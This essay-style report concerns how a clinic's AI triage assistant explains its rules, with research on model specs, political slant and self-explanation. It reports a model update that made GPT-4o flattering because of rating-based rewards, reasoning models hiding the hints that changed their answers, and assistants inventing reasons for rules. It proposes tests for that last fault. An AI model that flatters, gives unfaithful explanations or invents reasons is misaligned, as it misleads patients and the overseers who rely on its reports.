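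1. Which mistake did the clinic decide to put up with, and what did it get in return?
2. Your chest feels tight at 2 a.m. What would you do?
3. You think the clinic made the wrong choice. What could you do about it?

Patients answer in their own words, because they could guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. The right answer to the first question is that the clinic accepted more missed emergencies in return for fewer false alarms. On the second, a patient who can recite the figures but would still send a message has not learned what the statement was meant to teach. The answer to the third must include a person to contact, so "complain" isn't enough. Two people who didn't write the statement should mark the answers without knowing which text each patient read.

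The clinic should set a pass mark in advance, perhaps 16 of the 20 readers in each language. Testing 20 readers will expose a bad statement, but it can't show precisely how many patients would understand a good one. If 15 answer correctly, the share of all patients who would do so could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. If a group falls short, the clinic should rewrite the statement and try it on new readers. It could also telephone the first readers a week later and ask the 2 a.m. question again, since few patients will have the notice in front of them when they need it.

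The clinic shouldn't judge how clear the statement is by whether patients like the rule. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Debjani Saha and colleagues tested how well members of the public understood rules for making algorithms fair. People who understood a rule better tended to be more critical of it. If patients object more after reading the clinic's statement, it may be because they understood it.

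## Answering users who ask the system about its own rules

Few patients will read the clinic's statement before they write about a sore chest, but some will ask the assistant how it works. Its answer should match the statement. That can be hard to arrange because the assistant probably combines a program that scores messages with a general-purpose language model, bought from another company, that writes the replies. The language model didn't sort the messages, and it has no information about the threshold unless somebody supplies it. Without that information, a reply such as "I have no values, I only apply criteria" may sound modest, but it is a guess.

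### What a chatbot can know about its own rules

A chatbot's behaviour has several sources. Developers train the model to imitate examples and to produce replies that people or other models rate highly. Some also publish a document describing how they want it to behave. A company that builds a product on the model then writes a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users usually can't see. Separate filters may also check users' messages and the model's replies, and block some of them.

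| Where a rule comes from | Who sets it | What the model can report |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | What it has learned about itself, which may be wrong or out of date |
| Behaviour document | The model's developer | The text, if it has learned or received it, but not how closely it follows the text |
| System prompt | The developer or the deployer | The exact wording, unless the prompt asks for secrecy |
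| Separate filter or scoring program | Whoever runs the product | Nothing, unless the product passes on the result |

Training can contradict the behaviour document. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's document discouraged flattery. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had begun to reward the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who asked that model whether it flattered people could have received an accurate summary of the rule against flattery, even though the model wasn't following it.

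Filters cause a different confusion. When a filter blocks a message, the user may ask the model, "Why did you refuse?", even though the model didn't refuse and may never have seen the message. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows "what safeguards exist outside the model". Even an honest model that had memorised its maker's rules therefore couldn't explain every blocked message.

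### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a few hard rules that users and developers can't override, and many defaults that they can. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

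*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model can take a side when someone asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

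A chatbot whose maker has organised its rules around five values can't honestly tell people that no values shape its answers. OpenAI wrote in its March post that what counts as "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that intelligence alone doesn't settle which tradeoffs to make. Rudner made a similar point with his example of belt buckles.

Objectivity is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, so a campaign group could build a one-sided chatbot on OpenAI's model. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this group of promises unchanged. The promises don't cover other companies' products, which would include the clinic's assistant.

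The five values also conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach anyone what to do in a hard case. An example from the previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) is more instructive. A man describes himself as 41, with two young daughters, and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. In the recommended reply, the model declines to tailor its persuasion to him and offers general arguments for the other candidate. According to a note, anyone could otherwise get around the ban on manipulating particular people by pretending to be their target. So the rule gives honest users less help in order to make manipulation harder. If the man asks why, the model could explain this tradeoff, which "I have to stay neutral" would hide.

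Quoting a list of values seldom tells a user which one the system will prioritize when two conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values in conflict, and gave them to 12 models. The models' responses differed markedly in more than 70,000 cases.

A rule also doesn't show how the model behaves. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports. The March post explains that the text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the company has achieved, and that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 and later models followed the Spec more consistently than earlier ones. That is encouraging, but a model's statement that the Spec rules out a behaviour is still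 weak evidence that the model avoids it.

Anthropic published its equivalent, a long document called Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and the constitution as putting more weight on character. The constitution sets an unusually demanding standard of honesty, under which Claude should avoid white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. The clinic assistant's reply fails that standard even if it is true that a program has no values. Claude should by default keep its opinions on contested political questions to itself, much as a civil servant would, but it may acknowledge that it has a view while declining to give it, which is more candid than saying "I don't have opinions".

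OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model keep its instructions confidential. By default, OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 allowed a model to withhold confidential information but not to lie about it. Anthropic's constitution says that, whatever a deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. Claude should also refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk. These two requirements matter more for the clinic than the constitution's guidance on politics.

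### The US government's neutrality order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

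The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A model may therefore contain such judgments if its maker discloses them. The order lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

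The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies on 11 December 2025, in a memorandum numbered M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies are to obtain four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable-use policy
- model, system or data cards
- materials that help people use the product
- a way for users to report output that breaks the two principles

An agency that needs more can ask about training, system prompts, content filters, bias test results and changes made by third parties. The memorandum gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

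Asking for system prompts and filters is sensible, since they contain many of the deployer's choices. But the order would cover few of the judgments in the clinic's inventory. It concerns judgments that developers encode *intentionally*, which leaves out a threshold that nobody thought about, and "partisan or ideological" poorly describes a decision to spare the night nurse. Most of the documents go to the agency's buyers, not the public. The order also names one ideology as its example of what neutrality excludes, and a supporter of DEI programmes probably wouldn't consider that choice neutral.

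### Whether models that disclaim opinions still lean

Many chatbots tell users that they have no political opinions, but also help users write about political issues. Paul Röttger and colleagues tested this kind of writing help in *IssueBench* (2025). They took about 3,900 templates from real users' requests for writing help and combined them with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. This produced nearly 2.5 million prompts. The models often leaned the same way on an issue across many different requests, and different companies' models leaned in strikingly similar directions. On a subset of issues that divide Americans, all the models were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

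In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. The participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They perceived less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be more neutral. The study measured how people perceived the answers, which isn't the same as whether the answers were unfair, but it suggests that a slant can depend partly on a default that a sentence in the prompt would change.

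Some of the best-known evidence is weaker because many of the studies give models a political questionnaire and force them to pick an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examines this method using a popular test of 62 propositions. Models gave substantially different answers when free to reply in their own words, and rewording the instructions also changed the results. Forced-choice results may therefore be mostly an artefact of the test.

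The same dispute surrounds attempts to calculate a model's exchange rates between lives, which resemble the cost ratio implied by a threshold. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) made models choose between pairs of outcomes, and inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such results are very sensitive to small changes in method, including how the model is allowed to answer. I think they are right to distrust the exact ratio. *IssueBench* is much less exposed to this objection, because its models were only helping with writing and were not forced to state an opinion.

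Companies have reported better results from tests of their own products. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That rate covers all replies, most of which presumably concern recipes, code and homework, so the rate among political replies could be far higher. The following month Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay on each side of an issue. A Claude model graded the responses, rating Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97% and Llama 4 on 66%. A model could also handle both requests in every pair equally well and still favor one side when someone asks for only one essay and doesn't specify a side.

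Values include more than political slant. In *Values in the Wild*, Saffron Huang and colleagues (2025) used software to look for value judgments in Claude's replies across about 308,000 conversations that called for more than plain facts. They found 3,307 different values, and the most common were practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. This is hard to reconcile with a chatbot telling users that values play no part in its replies, though the finding doesn't prove that the model cares about anything.

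All the models in these studies are old, and newer ones may lean less or differently, but they are unlikely to be free of leanings. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that a model has to select facts, words and emphasis, and that any selection favours somebody. They propose eight ways to come closer to neutrality, including refusing, presenting several reasonable views, being open about a slant, and ensuring that people can choose among models with different slants. Each has a drawback. For instance, a model that refuses every political question gives a voter no help, and someone still has to decide which questions are political. A model that only approximates neutrality could justify saying "I try to present the main views fairly, and may not always manage it", but not "I am neutral".

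### Whether models can explain what they did

A model generates an explanation of its decision the same way it generates everything else, by producing likely text, so the explanation may not describe what happened inside the model.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint.

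The same problem is clearer in simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some internal components estimated the rough size of the answer while others worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model incorrectly described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably picked up that explanation from people's writing.

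Models can sometimes describe their own tradeoffs accurately, though. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options, such as two flats, according to hidden weights, such as how much natural light mattered compared with quiet. Nobody told the models the weights, yet they could report them fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports. A user who asks "What tradeoff are you making?" wants something close to this. If a developer could train this ability reliably and check it, it would be worth offering to users.

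None of this would help the clinic's assistant as it stands. Those experiments test whether a model can report on its own workings, but the patient wants to know about a different program. A committee set that program's threshold in January, and even a language model that could report perfectly on itself would have to look it up.

### Choosing an answer

The assistant can deny that values are involved, attribute them to the people who made the choice, state the tradeoff, or admit that it doesn't know. The right response depends on what the patient asked and what the clinic's records contain.

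A denial suits only a patient who is really asking about something else, such as the heavy drinker who wants to know whether the assistant disapproves:

> No. I'm not here to judge how you live. A nurse may ask how much you drink, because it can affect your treatment.

Attribution on its own is thin. "The clinic sets the rules" gives a patient no idea that the rules leave emergencies waiting. So when a patient asks how the assistant ranks messages, or whether it has values that affect the ranking, it should name the people and give the tradeoff:

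> Two managers and our head nurse, Jo Marsh, chose how cautious our sorting program is. At their setting, about 35 in every 100 emergencies wait among the routine messages. A more cautious setting would leave about 9 waiting but send the nurses about 115 more false alarms a month, and we have only one nurse at night. If your problem could be urgent, please call instead of writing.

This reply doesn't use "I" because the model that writes it didn't do the sorting. The Spanish version should add that more than half of the emergencies written in Spanish wait. If the patient has already described symptoms, the reply should begin with the advice to call.

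A patient may ask about one message in particular. The assistant can answer that only if the clinic connects it to the log of scores:

> Your message from last night scored 0.35. A message reaches a nurse at once if it scores 0.40 or higher or contains a phrase on our list, so yours went into the ordinary queue. The score is an estimate and may be wrong. If you still feel unwell, please call now.

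**When the threshold is confidential.** Suppose the vendor's contract forbids the clinic to reveal the number. The assistant can keep it secret without pretending that it doesn't exist:

> The sorting program uses a cutoff, but I'm not allowed to tell you the number. With that cutoff, about 35 in every 100 emergencies wait among the routine messages. Jo Marsh, our head nurse, can tell you more about how we chose it. If your problem could be urgent, please call.

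"There is no fixed cutoff" would be a lie. "We look at every message individually" would be true in the sense that the program scores each message separately, but it would mislead nearly everyone. "I don't know" would be false if the number is in the system prompt.

**When nobody recorded the reason.** The inventory may have a blank beside the rule that unreadable messages count as routine. A patient who asks why should get something like this:

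> I don't know why the program puts messages it can't read into the ordinary queue. The clinic has no record of the reason, and I would only be guessing if I suggested one. If your message may have arrived garbled, please call. You can also ask Jo Marsh to change the rule.

The model may have no information about a blocked message, so the product itself should display a fixed sentence, such as "A filter stopped this message before it reached the assistant," along with the telephone number.

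### Why "I don't know" is better than a good guess

A language model could easily have told that patient, "Unreadable messages are mostly adverts and accidental taps, so we keep our nurses free for people who need them." This sounds sensible and, for all anyone knows, is correct. But suppose a programmer picked the rule one afternoon and recorded no reason. A patient who accepts the invented reason will stop asking, while one who doubts it will argue about adverts, which nobody at the clinic ever considered. Either way, the clinic gets credit for deliberation that never took place. The next patient to ask may get a different but equally plausible reason.

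"I don't know" is less satisfying, but it doesn't mislead patients, and it leaves them with somebody to ask. It also helps the clinic, because if the log shows that the assistant has given this answer 12 times about unreadable messages, Marsh knows which rule to look at first.

An assistant that answers "I don't know" to every awkward question is as evasive as one that claims to have no values. The clinic does know why it chose 0.40, or at least what reason the minutes give, so the assistant should say "I don't know" only when the records give no reason. The clinic can put its written statement and its inventory into the system prompt, blanks included, and instruct the model to give a reason only if one appears there, though models don't always follow instructions.

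The clinic should therefore test how often the assistant invents reasons for its rules. Staff could write 60 questions, half of them in Spanish, about rules with no recorded reason, and count the invented reasons in the replies. Even if they find none, the true rate could be as high as 5%. At 200 such questions a month, up to 10 patients a month could be given an invented reason. The clinic should also repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the language model, because the replies can change even if the system prompt doesn't.
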